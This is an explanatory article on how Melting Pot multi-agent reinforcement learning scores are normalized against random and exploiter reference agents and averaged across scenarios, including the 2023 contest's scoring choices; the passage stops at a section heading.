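# How Melting Pot scores are normalized and averaged, and what a high score shows

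## What Melting Pot tests and the return it starts from

Melting Pot is a suite of multiplayer games for testing how artificial agents behave among players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 game worlds and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) described a second version with more than 50 worlds and more than 250 tests. Both teams worked mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

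Researchers usually give each learning algorithm a single score. They take the average reward its agents collect in each test, rescale it so that different games share a common range, and average over the tests. In 2023 the organizers of an international contest ranked teams by this score and treated it as a measure of "cooperative intelligence". But agents can also collect a lot of reward by exploiting the other players or by being skilled at the game. To tell which of these explains a high score, one has to know what agents are rewarded for and whose reward goes into the average.

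### Rewards, returns and mixed motives

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings in a game and picks an action. The state of the game then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The agent's policy is the resulting rule, which assigns probabilities to its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. An episode is one play-through of a game, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode.

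Melting Pot's games take place on a two-dimensional grid. An agent typically sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it. It can step, turn or use whatever tools the game provides, but it isn't told the rules. In the first release, an episode usually lasted 1,000 steps, and the designers trained each of their own agents for a billion steps per game.

When several agents play the same game, their interests may coincide or clash. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a shared kitchen where every cook earns the same reward for a finished dish, the cooks' interests coincide completely. Most Melting Pot games fall between these extremes, and researchers call them mixed-motive games. In these, the players could all do well together, but each is tempted to do something that leaves the others worse off.

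In Clean Up, a game for seven players, a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects from an orchard. A nearby river fills with pollution at a steady rate. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but only from close by, so a player that cleans has to leave the orchard and earns nothing while it works. All players benefit from a clean river, so each is tempted to leave the cleaning to the others. Players also have a beam that removes any player it hits from the game for 50 steps.

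### Substrates, populations and scenarios

Agents that learn together adapt to one another. Seven agents might settle into a routine in which the same two always clean, and earn excellent returns in training. If a stranger replaces one of the cleaners, the routine may collapse. Other branches of machine learning guard against this kind of overfitting by testing on data that wasn't used in training. This takes a lot of work for games, because each new test environment is roughly a new computer game to design and build. Leibo and colleagues reduced that work by changing the players in a familiar game, which creates a new test because the other players are part of each agent's environment.

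In Melting Pot, the *substrate* is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The agents under test are the *focal population*, and they play with a *background population* of bots that the designers built in advance. Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a substrate, a background population and a fixed number of players from each population. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but never with the test's bots. The agents stop learning once the test begins.

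To build a bot, the designers choose a behavior and invent a training reward to produce it. For instance, they can train a bot to harass others by rewarding it for hitting them with the beam. Where one reward is not enough, a short script switches between several learned behaviors, as in the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and discard those that do not behave as intended.

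A scenario is in *resident mode* when the focal agents outnumber the bots, and in *visitor mode* when the bots outnumber them. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic, so they have to drive acceptably in both cases. Some scenarios, such as matches between two teams of four, have equal numbers and belong to neither mode. The first release also included a test without bots, in which copies of a single policy filled every place. In Clean Up, agents that never clean score poorly on this test, and so do agents that do little besides clean.

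Four of the nine Clean Up scenarios in the second version give an idea of the range:

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What pays for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, visitor | 3 | 4 | Clean much of the time and rarely eat | Collect apples and leave the river to the bots |
| 1, resident | 4 | 3 | Collect apples and never clean | Do all the cleaning, then reach the apples before the bots finish them |
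| 2, visitor | 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and so on | Clean while the bots eat |
| 4, resident | 6 | 1 | Cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning | Keep two agents at the river for part of the time |

No fixed behavior does well in all four scenarios. For example, a population that only harvests does well in scenario 0, but in scenario 1 nobody cleans for it.

### The focal per-capita return

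The raw result of a scenario is the mean return of the focal agents, with the bots left out. In a slightly condensed notation, the definition that Leibo and colleagues give is

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})\right]$$

where

- $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate and $N$ the number of players in it, seven for Clean Up;
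- $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ is the seating plan, with $c_i = 1$ if player $i$ is focal and $c_i = 0$ if it is a bot;
- $m$ is the number of focal players, that is, the number of ones in $\mathbf{c}$;
- $f$ and $g$ are the focal and the background population, each a probability distribution over policies, or in plainer terms a bag from which the evaluator draws players;
- $h_i$ is the bag for place $i$, written $h_i(\pi) = f(\pi)^{c_i} g(\pi)^{1-c_i}$, which comes to $f$ when $c_i = 1$ and to $g$ when $c_i = 0$;
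- $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$ is the line-up after the draw;
- $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})$ is the return that player $i$ can expect with that line-up;
- $\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ is the average over all possible line-ups, where the evaluator draws each $\pi_i$ independently from its own bag $h_i$.

The factor $c_i$ multiplies every bot's return by zero, and the division by $m$ turns the remaining sum into a mean per focal agent.

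Take an invented episode of Clean Up with three focal agents and four bots, so that $\mathbf{c} = (1,1,1,0,0,0,0)$ and $m = 3$. The focal agents collect 120, 90 and 60 apples. The bots, busy at the river, collect 10, 20, 5 and 15. The focal per-capita return for this episode is

$$\frac{120 + 90 + 60}{3} = 90.$$

The mean over all seven players would be $320/7$, or about 46. If the focal agents get the same 270 apples and the bots get none, the focal agents' mean is still 90. It is also 90 if one focal agent takes all 270 apples and the other two get none. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not depend on how the focal agents divide the apples. They do so in discussing a different game, where agents that learned to take turns at a defensible patch of apples would share the harvest more evenly but score no higher.

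A single episode gives one sample of the quantity in the formula. The draws and the chance events within a game vary from episode to episode, so evaluators run many episodes and average the results.

The evaluator fills each focal place independently, so a population of specialists may not be drawn in the right mixture. Suppose that two of seven trained agents always clean and the other five always harvest. In scenario 1 the evaluator draws four of them with replacement. The chance that none of the four is a cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, about 26%. The three bots never clean either, so nobody would clean the river in about a quarter of the episodes. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted agents that can take on either job as the situation requires.

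### Why the bots' returns do not count

The designers give two reasons for a focal measure. First, it is easy to interpret. In the example, 90 means 90 apples for each agent under test. Second, every algorithm faces the same bots, so when two algorithms get different results over enough episodes, the difference comes from the agents they produced. That is a considerable advantage for a benchmark meant mainly to compare learning algorithms.

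Agapiou and colleagues also argue against using the total return of all players, because the measure has to work for every game in Melting Pot, and in zero-sum games that total is always zero. If a focal agent beats a bot at rock-paper-scissors, it gets +1 and the bot gets −1; if it loses, the scores are reversed. The total is zero in both cases, so it can't show whether the focal agent won or lost.

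This second argument establishes less than the first. It rules out the total as the single measure for the whole suite, but leaves open whether the total would be better in games like Clean Up, where it varies greatly with how the players behave. The designers did not consider the focal return sufficient for judging agents intended for deployment, and proposed the bots' return as a secondary measure for that purpose.

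### The baseline agents

Both Melting Pot reports include results for a few learning algorithms, which later work uses for comparison. The simplest is ACB, short for "actor-critic baseline", a standard method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates the reward still to come. The first release called it A3C, but Agapiou and colleagues renamed it because their version had come to differ greatly from the published A3C algorithm. V-MPO is a newer general-purpose algorithm that held state-of-the-art results on many single-agent benchmarks at the time of the first release. OPRE is the only one of the three designed for multiplayer games. Its policy has two levels, and during training it can use what the other players observe.

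The designers also trained a *prosocial* variant of each algorithm. A prosocial agent learns from an equal share of the whole group's reward, while an ordinary agent learns only from its own. In Clean Up, a prosocial agent therefore gets reward during training whenever anyone eats an apple that its cleaning made possible. Rewards are shared only in training, and in a test its return counts like any other agent's. Two further reference agents, one that acts at random and one that trains on the test scenario itself, set the scale for the scores.

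### The 2023 contest and its successor

The largest public trial of the measure was a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the organizers' announcement, defines cooperative intelligence informally as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across diverse environments and partners. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that it drew over 600 participants. Teams had to submit one population for each of four substrates:

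- Clean Up, with seven players;
- Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, where eight players gather tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting and then settle accounts in pairs;
- Allelopathic Harvest, where sixteen players plant berries that ripen faster the more one color dominates, though the players disagree about which color they like;
- Territory: Rooms, where nine players start in rooms of their own and earn reward from walls they have claimed, and where they can break into a neighbor's room and remove the neighbor for good.

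During development, teams could practice on 22 public scenarios and inspect the bots in them. The organizers built another 51 scenarios and kept the details private. In an intermediate phase, they scored new submissions on 12 of these, so that teams could see roughly how well their agents did on unfamiliar scenarios and adjust them. For the final phase, 23 teams each picked up to three of their earlier submissions, and the best of these counted. The number of episodes per scenario rose from 4 in development to 20 in the intermediate phase and 80 in the final, which made the final averages much less subject to luck than those on the early leaderboard.

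None of the four substrates is zero-sum, so the total return of all players would have been informative in each. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as that total, but they ranked the teams by focal per-capita return. They had first restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goals while promoting welfare, so a team can get a good return by cooperating, though it may not do so.

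The following year, many of the same organizers ran the Concordia contest for agents built on large language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-only substrates. Players haggle over the price of fruit, decide whether to join a strike, or try to agree on a pub for the evening. An overseeing program, the game master, determines the results of their actions. All entries ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and teams submitted only the code around it, such as the part that manages an agent's memory. The contest kept the resident and visitor modes and the separation between public and held-out scenarios, of which there were 14. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams reached the evaluation.

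In the Cooperative AI Foundation's contest announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, the organizers planned to rank agents by average returns again. They ended up relying mainly on Elo ratings, computed from comparisons between agents, because each substrate had randomized settings that made raw scores hard to compare.

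## The exploiter, the random agent and the 0-to-1 scale

Returns vary widely in size from game to game. In the first release of Melting Pot, prosocial ACB agents earned 380 each in one Clean Up scenario, while in an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors no baseline averaged more than 0.09. An average of the raw returns from these two games would depend almost entirely on Clean Up. The designers therefore rescale the returns in each scenario before averaging, using reference agents that have played the same scenario.

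### How the designers make the reference agents

The random agent chooses among its possible actions with equal probability at every step, regardless of what it observes, so it needs no training. The designers treat its return as a rough lower bound, the amount a player gets without any skill.

The upper bound comes from an *exploiter*, an ACB agent trained directly in one test scenario, with the bots present, for up to a billion steps and with its own return as the only reward. In the second version, some exploiters use OPRE instead. The agents under test never get this practice. The exploiter is so named because it is trained to make the most of one particular set of bots, which may mean robbing them, cooperating with them or keeping away from them, depending on the scenario.

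The bots do not learn, so they are a fixed part of the game for the exploiter. If the scenario has only one focal place, the exploiter faces a single-player problem of finding the behavior that earns the highest return against these bots, which game theorists call a best response. If there are more focal places, several exploiters learn at the same time, each to increase its own return. Like any other group of selfish players, they can then all end up with less than they would get by cooperating, however well they have adapted to the bots.

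### One formula, two rules

The rescaling is called min-max normalization:

$$s = \frac{\bar{R} - L}{H - L}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the focal per-capita return of the population under test, $L$ is the return that scores 0, and $H$ is the return that scores 1. A population whose return lies halfway between $L$ and $H$ scores 0.5.

The raw returns that Leibo and colleagues published allow a worked example. In scenario 1 of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, the random agent earned about −1.5 and the exploiter 161.2. (In the second version's rules, a player loses 10 points if the beam hits it twice in quick succession, which is how a return can fall below zero.) V-MPO earned 125.5, so its score is

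$$\frac{125.5 - (-1.5)}{161.2 - (-1.5)} = \frac{127.0}{162.7} \approx 0.78.$$

Prosocial ACB earned 14.0, so it scores $15.5/162.7$, or about 0.10. As long as $H$ is larger than $L$, the formula preserves the ranking of populations in a scenario and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

There are two rules for choosing $L$ and $H$, and they are easy to confuse:

- The *random-to-exploiter rule* sets $L$ to the random agent's return and $H$ to the exploiter's.
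- The *worst-to-best rule* sets $L$ to the lowest return of any reference agent in the scenario and $H$ to the highest. The reference agents include the random agent, the exploiter and all the baselines.

Both Melting Pot teams describe the random agent and the exploiter as rough bounds but normalize by the worst-to-best rule. They note that the two rules often agree, as in the example above, where the random agent did worst and the exploiter best. But a count of the published returns shows that at least one baseline earned more than the exploiter in roughly a third of the first release's scenarios.

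The scores below come from the same set of returns and show how far apart the rules can be.

| Scenario | Random agent | Exploiter | Agent scored, with its return | Random-to-exploiter score | Worst-to-best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest, 1 | −1.5 | 161.2 | V-MPO, 125.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, 0 | 10.1 | 16.1 | Prosocial V-MPO, 24.5 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Impassable, 0 | 198.6 | 268.9 | ACB, 211.7 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
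| King of the Hill, 1 | −990.6 | −991.1 | V-MPO, 627.8 | about −3,200 | 1.00 |

In Commons Harvest, a baseline beat the exploiter and became the new ceiling. In Collaborative Cooking, V-MPO earned 125.0, well below the random agent. This lowered the floor and tripled ACB's normalized score, even though ACB's play had not changed. In King of the Hill, the exploiter scored half a point below the random agent, so the random-to-exploiter rule divides by −0.5. This reverses the ranking and gives by far the best agent a huge negative score. The worst-to-best rule avoids this problem because its range is never negative.

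### The contest's change of rule

The 2023 contest began with the random-to-exploiter rule. Some time before November 1, the organizers announced that their calculation did not match the Melting Pot 2.0 report (*Evaluation Score Update*, posted on the forum of AIcrowd, which hosted the contest). They switched to the worst-to-best rule and recalculated the leaderboard. The new rule applied to all later phases, including the final.

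The contest version differs from the original in its reference pool. In the two Melting Pot reports, the pool includes the agents under test, so in every scenario the worst agent scores 0, the best scores 1, and none can fall outside that range. The contest used the agents of the 2.0 report as a fixed pool. AIcrowd (2023) therefore warned on the contest page that a team could score below 0 if it did worse than the worst baseline, or above 1 if it did better than the best.

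Changing the rule can reorder teams, because it changes how much each scenario weighs in a team's average. The organizers told participants that they did not expect the ranking to change, since the new rule would shrink everyone's score in a scenario by the same factor. This is right for a single scenario in which a baseline had beaten the exploiter. In the Commons Harvest row of the table, for example, the switch multiplies every score by $6.0/14.4$, or about 0.42. But the factor is 1 in the Allelopathic Harvest row, and in the cooking row the scores of ordinary agents go up.

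The switch mattered for at least one of the 22 public scenarios. In scenario 1 of Clean Up, where the bots never clean, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the original rule, applied literally, would have divided by a number close to zero or by a negative one. The organizers do not discuss this case in their notice.

All 51 held-out scenarios in the final were new, so the 2.0 report could not contain any returns for them. Trivedi and colleagues write that they normalized the scores with the best and worst baselines from that report, but they do not explain how they obtained a range for each new scenario. The organizers may have run the old baselines on the new scenarios, and they may or may not have trained new exploiters. Whether they did matters because a range without an exploiter can have a much lower ceiling. In scenario 1 of the first release's Territory: Rooms, where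 one focal agent joins eight aggressive bots, the exploiter earned 273.4 and the best baseline 27.3. That baseline scores 0.09 if the exploiter is in the pool and 1 if it is not.

### Exploiters that learn nothing useful

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios, out of more than 250, in which the original exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five of them are from a repeated two-player rock-paper-scissors game. For those five, the designers replaced the ACB exploiter with an OPRE exploiter, which did very well. So high scores were possible in these scenarios, and the ACB exploiter failed because of its learning algorithm.

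Three of the eleven remaining cases are in King of the Hill, where two teams of four compete to control an area in the middle of the map. In the first release, the exploiter's return of −991.1 over a 1,000-step episode implies that the bots held the hill almost from start to finish. Leibo and colleagues explain that the bots are strong opponents and that learning to beat them from scratch is hard. An agent that loses whatever it does gets almost no information about how to improve. The baselines trained against one another instead, so their opponents started out as weak as they were and improved at a similar pace. This worked very well for V-MPO, which earned 627.8 in the same scenario, but ACB still lost badly with −895.0.

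When the exploiter fails, the worst-to-best rule gives a score of 1 to whichever baseline did best, however modest its result. In scenario 0 of King of the Hill, V-MPO roughly broke even with the bots, at −3.2, but it scores 1 because all the other reference agents were below −960. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high in such cases.

The exploiter can also be a poor ceiling when the bots are easy to deal with, because its selfishness can lower its own return. In the Clean Up returns from the first release, it is a good ceiling in one scenario and a poor one in another. ACB, OPRE and V-MPO, trained in the ordinary way, never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing when they played among themselves. In scenario 0 they still collected between 91.5 and 330.6 apples each, so the bots must have been cleaning for them. The exploiter collected 722.6, far more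 than any baseline, which makes it a demanding ceiling there. In scenario 1, however, the exploiter and all three ordinary baselines earned 0.0. Each exploiter would have gained if another had cleaned, but none did. Prosocial V-MPO, trained on shared reward, earned 28.4 and so set the top of the scale.

Nobody knows how close 28.4 is to the highest achievable score. The same agents earned 188.6 each when they played only with one another. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because free-riding bots eat some of the apples in scenario 1, but the gap gives little reason to think that 28.4 is near the maximum.

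Commons Harvest: Open has a similar problem. An apple patch regrows only while some apples are left on it, and a player who leaves the last apple risks losing it to someone else. In scenario 0 the exploiter earned 16.1 after training with the actual bots for up to a billion steps. The three ordinary baselines, which are selfish and had never trained with those bots, earned 16.1 or 16.2. Prosocial OPRE and prosocial V-MPO earned 23.7 and 24.5.

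### Random agents that do too well or too badly

Random play does not always score worst. When all the players in Commons Harvest: Open were random agents, they earned 30.0 each, almost twice as much as players in a group of ordinary selfish agents. This is probably because the random agents were too clumsy to strip the patches bare.

In Collaborative Cooking, where every dish earns all the cooks a reward, random play can even earn the highest return. In scenario 0 the bots are competent cooks, and Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent outperformed every other agent. It mostly stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them, so the random agent scores 1 under the worst-to-best rule. The random-to-exploiter rule reverses the scale here, because the exploiter's return is below the random agent's. An agent that obstructs the bots even more than the exploiter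 did scores above 1.

The first release had a milder version of this problem. In the cooking row of the table above, none of the baselines had learned to cook, and all of them earned 0.0 when they played without bots. ACB still gets a worst-to-best score of 0.60, because the bots earned its return for it and V-MPO interfered with the bots so much. The random agent scores 0.51 on this scale.

The contest had such cases too. In one of its public Territory: Rooms scenarios, focal agents visit bots that do nothing. The random agent did better there than some of the trained agents, though worse than most, so a score of 0 in that scenario is worse than random play.

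Coins has the opposite defect. In this two-player game, taking a coin of the other player's color costs the other player points. Two players who take every coin they can reach usually end up around zero, while two who leave each other's coins alone can earn large positive returns. The random agent ends up far below zero. Suppose it earns −200, the best reference agent earns 20, and mutual cooperation would earn 200. An agent that takes every coin and ends up at 0 then scores $200/220$, or 0.91. If the top of the scale were mutual cooperation instead, it would score 0.50. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and confirmed that the high scores were spurious, since none of the algorithms had learned to cooperate.

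In each of these cases, the scenario still ranks the tested agents correctly by return, provided that the range is positive, but the score itself is hard to interpret. A score of 0.6 might mean that an agent has mastered most of a difficult game or that one of the baselines got in its partners' way in a cooking scenario, and readers need the raw returns to tell which.

### Scores above 1

Eight of the 23 teams in the contest's final scored above 1, meaning that, averaged over the held-out scenarios, they did better than the best reference agent for each scenario. This is harder than beating any one baseline, because the best reference agent may be ACB in one scenario and prosocial V-MPO in the next. A single baseline averages 1 only if it is the best in every scenario. Where the reference pool includes an exploiter, these teams have also beaten an agent that practiced with the test's bots.

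A team can average above 1 without beating the best reference agent in every scenario. For example, a team that scores 3.0 in one scenario and 0.5 in three others averages 1.125, although it did worse than the best reference agent in those three.

A score above 1 doesn't show that play was near-optimal, because the formula contains no term for the best possible return in a scenario. If that return is $B$, a perfect population would score $(B-L)/(H-L)$, which could be 1.05 in one scenario and 10 in another. Under the random-to-exploiter rule, prosocial V-MPO scored 2.40 in Commons Harvest, so an optimal population would score at least that much. Under the worst-to-best rule, the same play scores 1, and the optimal score is still unknown.

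The contest's ceilings were probably often low. Agapiou and colleagues describe their baselines as off-the-shelf methods that they did not tune carefully, and they encourage researchers to run their own. Fairly small technical choices seem to have mattered a lot. On average, ACB ranked last of the three algorithms in the first release but top in the second. The designers' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from the addition of PopArt, which keeps rewards of very different sizes on a manageable scale during training. V-MPO had used PopArt from the start.

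The contest's top-ranked entry also suggests that people who understood the rules of the games could find a lot of reward that the trained baselines had missed. The entry was a set of hand-written rules, one for each game, which its developers refined by watching what went wrong. Trivedi and colleagues call Melting Pot an unsolved problem and see plenty of room for higher scores in the vast majority of scenarios.

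### Other reference points and what they cost

For games like Clean Up, Leibo and colleagues suggest exploiters that share their reward within the focal group. These fit the score better because they are trained on the mean return of all focal agents, which the score depends on, while a selfish exploiter tries to raise only its own return. With a single focal agent, the two kinds are identical, so the change would matter only in scenarios with several focal agents.

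However, shared reward can make learning harder. When the reward depends on everyone's actions, an agent struggles to tell which of its own helped, and it may become lazy and rely on the others. In one scenario of Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, ordinary OPRE earned 165.7 and prosocial OPRE earned 3.1. An evaluator would therefore have to train both kinds of exploiter and use the better result, which nearly doubles the training required in scenarios with several focal agents.

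For the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues rescaled the raw scores by each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum instead of using reference agents. These bounds do not depend on how well a learning algorithm was trained, and no agent can score above 1. The average score was 0.426 overall but varied widely between scenarios, and in one of them agents came close to 90% of the maximum.

To set such bounds, the designers must work out the extreme payoffs of each scenario. That is feasible for haggling over fruit, where the prices and the number of deals are limited, but it would be much harder for a thousand steps of Clean Up with seven players. A theoretical maximum may also be unreachable in practice. If the highest payoff in a haggling scenario requires the other merchant to accept a terrible price, and the bot in that role never does, even a perfect agent scores below 1. Unless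 the bounds account for the bots' behavior, an average of 0.426 doesn't mean that agents obtained 43% of what they could have.

For the same reason, the figure does not show that Concordia's entrants were weaker than the Melting Pot teams that scored above 1. It also cannot show whether 0.426 is good for an agent of that kind. Judging that required a reference agent, so Smith and colleagues compared the entries with a baseline called the rational agent and found that only five did significantly better.

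Human scores are the most familiar alternative for the top of the scale. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind tested one learning algorithm on 49 Atari video games. They set a random agent's score to 0% and a professional human games tester's score to 100%. Readers could see at once how well the algorithm played, and "human level" became a standard target in the field. But the tester had practiced each game for only about two hours, so 100% meant competent play, and later agents scored far above it. As with the Melting Pot baselines, the top of the scale was one player's result and gave little indication of the highest possible score.

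A human reference would be expensive for Melting Pot. One resident scenario of Commons Harvest: Closed has fourteen focal places, so each session would need fourteen people who had learned the game by trial and error. The result would also depend on who they were, how long they had practiced and whether they could talk to one another. The expense is easier to justify for agents that will have to deal with people, because human groups are then a relevant comparison.

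The most direct way to improve the scale is to look harder for the best response. In the notation for the focal per-capita return, the ideal ceiling is

$$H^{*} = \max_{f}\, \bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g),$$

the highest return that any focal population $f$ can expect in the substrate $\mathcal{M}$ with the seating plan $\mathbf{c}$ and the background population $g$. With this ceiling, a score above 1 could arise only by luck in a limited number of episodes. Nobody can calculate $H^{*}$ for a game of this size. But every agent that plays the scenario gives a lower bound on it, up to sampling error, so evaluators can train several kinds of agent on the scenario and keep the highest result. They could also start the exploiter from an agent that has already learned the game in self-play, which might spare it the hopeless early losses in King of the Hill.

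Training an exploiter for a billion steps on each scenario in Melting Pot 2.0 takes about 250 billion steps in total, roughly five times as many as training a baseline once on every substrate. Each further algorithm or repeated run adds another 250 billion. Better exploiters would also raise $H$ and so lower the scores of agents already tested. Evaluators would have to fix the range for each version of the benchmark and publish the raw returns next to the scores, as Leibo and colleagues did, so that others can recalculate old results when someone trains a better exploiter.

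## Averaging over scenarios and substrates

After normalization, a contest entry had one score for each of the 51 held-out scenarios, which the organizers had to combine into a single number. Trivedi and colleagues define a population's cooperative intelligence as its expected return on scenarios drawn from a probability distribution over situations that call for cooperation. They do not specify the distribution, so in practice the averaging rule determines it. If one scenario counts twice as much as another, the score measures performance in a world where agents meet that situation twice as often.

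### How much one scenario counts

The rule that AIcrowd announced on the contest page has two steps. The evaluator first averages a team's scores over the scenarios of each substrate, and then averages the four substrate scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} s_{kj}$$

Here $K$ is the number of substrates, $n_k$ is the number of scenarios in substrate $k$, and $s_{kj}$ is the normalized score in scenario $j$ of that substrate. Each scenario in substrate $k$ therefore has weight $1/(K n_k)$. A flat average over all scenarios, regardless of substrate, gives each the same weight.

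The two rules differ whenever some substrates have more scenarios than others. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the 22 public scenarios, which give these weights:

| Substrate | Public scenarios | One scenario, announced rule | One scenario, flat average | Whole substrate, announced rule | Whole substrate, flat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 1/12 | 1/22 | 25% | 14% |
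| Clean Up | 9 | 1/36 | 1/22 | 25% | 41% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 6 | 1/24 | 1/22 | 25% | 27% |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | 1/16 | 1/22 | 25% | 18% |

Under the announced rule, one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counts as much as three Clean Up scenarios. If every scenario counted equally, Clean Up would make up two fifths of the score.

The argument for the announced rule is that the number of scenarios is a poor guide to a game's importance. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios feature bots that clean in response to other players' cleaning. In a flat average, these variations on one idea would make up 23% of the score, compared with 14% under the announced rule. But the announced rule gives an average over three scenarios the same weight as an average over nine, which is a more reliable measure of how well agents play a game.

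Weighting substrates equally also gives more weight to kinds of game that appear in many substrates. Agapiou and colleagues list about fifty substrates for the second version, of which fifteen are "in the matrix" games like the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma and seven are set in kitchens. An average by substrate over the whole suite would give the matrix games almost a third of the weight.

It is unclear which rule the organizers used in the final. Trivedi and colleagues write that they averaged the scores "across scenarios and substrates", which could describe either. The choice made no difference in the practice phase, because each substrate had three scenarios. But the final's 51 scenarios could not be divided equally among four substrates, so the two rules could give different scores. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the contest data in *Beyond the high score* and plotted each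 entry's mean over all 51 scenarios, which is a flat average.

### Why the width of the range acts as a weight

The nominal weights are only part of the story, because normalization adds weights of its own. Let $w_j$ be the weight of scenario $j$ and $D_j = H_j - L_j$ the width of its range. The gap between the final scores of teams A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_j w_j\left(\frac{R_{Aj}-L_j}{D_j} - \frac{R_{Bj}-L_j}{D_j}\right) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{D_j}\,(R_{Aj}-R_{Bj})$$

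where $R_{Aj}$ and $R_{Bj}$ are the teams' raw returns. The zero point $L_j$ cancels out. If an evaluator moves a scenario's whole range up or down and keeps its width, every team gains or loses the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. The width does not cancel. Each point of raw return in scenario $j$ is worth $w_j/D_j$, so halving the width doubles the scenario's influence on the ranking. A bad baseline that lowers the floor while the ceiling stays put makes the range wider, and so reduces that influence.

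A small invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two teams play two scenarios of equal weight.

| Team | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Score if both ranges are 0 to 10 | Score if the second range is 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

X leads Y by 4 points in the first scenario and trails by 3 in the second. If the two scenarios have equal ranges, X has the higher average. If the second range is narrower than 7.5, Y does, even though neither team has played any differently.

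If A earns more than B in every scenario, every term in the formula is positive, and no choice of weights or widths can put B ahead. But if each team beats the other in at least one scenario, some widths put A first and others put B first, so the ranking depends partly on the reference agents.

The contest's change of normalization altered the widths of only some ranges, so it could have reordered the teams, though AIcrowd may have been right in practice to expect the same ranking. Suppose the switch halved everyone's score in one public Clean Up scenario, where team A had been a full point ahead of team B. A's overall lead would shrink by $0.5/36$, or about 0.014. In an Allelopathic Harvest scenario, it would shrink by $0.5/12$, or about 0.042. Only teams that were already close would trade places. The exception is a scenario whose old range was close to zero, such as scenario 1 of Clean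 Up, which can outweigh all the others combined. Correcting its range could rearrange the whole leaderboard.

Weak reference agents therefore affect how much each raw point counts in the average, as well as how a score should be interpreted. In the Territory: Rooms scenario where the exploiter earned ten times as much as the best baseline, each raw point would count about eleven times as much if the exploiter were left out. In Coins, the random agent's very low return makes each raw point count less, because it widens the range so much that differences between trained agents barely change the normalized score.

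### Teams that excel in only a few games

Trivedi and colleagues found that the contest's top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Such teams can rank highly because, in an average, a high enough score in one substrate makes up for low scores in others. A team with substrate scores of 2.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 1.05 and finishes ahead of a team that scores 1.0 in all four.

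The organizers used a statistical model to estimate the abilities of eight submissions. The submission with the best overall score ranked last of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while one of the weakest overall ranked first in Allelopathic Harvest. Some of the unevenness came from a simple mistake. One of the top six teams mixed up the codes for red and blue in Allelopathic Harvest, where the strategy depended on color. The team discovered the mistake on the last day and reported doing quite poorly in that game.

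The organizers later thought that ranking teams by their scores in each substrate would have prevented anyone from winning by excelling in only a few. This is puzzling if they followed the announced rule, which already gives the substrates equal weight. Either they used a flat average in the final, or they had a stronger remedy in mind, such as ranking the teams within each substrate and combining the ranks. The specialist in the example above would then place first in one substrate and behind its all-round rival in the other three, however large its win. The drawback is that a narrow win would count as much as a large one.

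They also suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. If so, teams could tune their agents to particular games and still do well in the final, and averaging the scores differently would not have prevented this.

A team's scores on different substrates are hard to compare. Tešić and colleagues point out that a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another is not necessarily better at the second, because the second may be easier. Similarly, a Melting Pot team that scores 1.8 in Clean Up and 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have faced weaker baselines in Clean Up. Comparing two teams on the same substrate avoids this problem.

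### Why the baselines changed places

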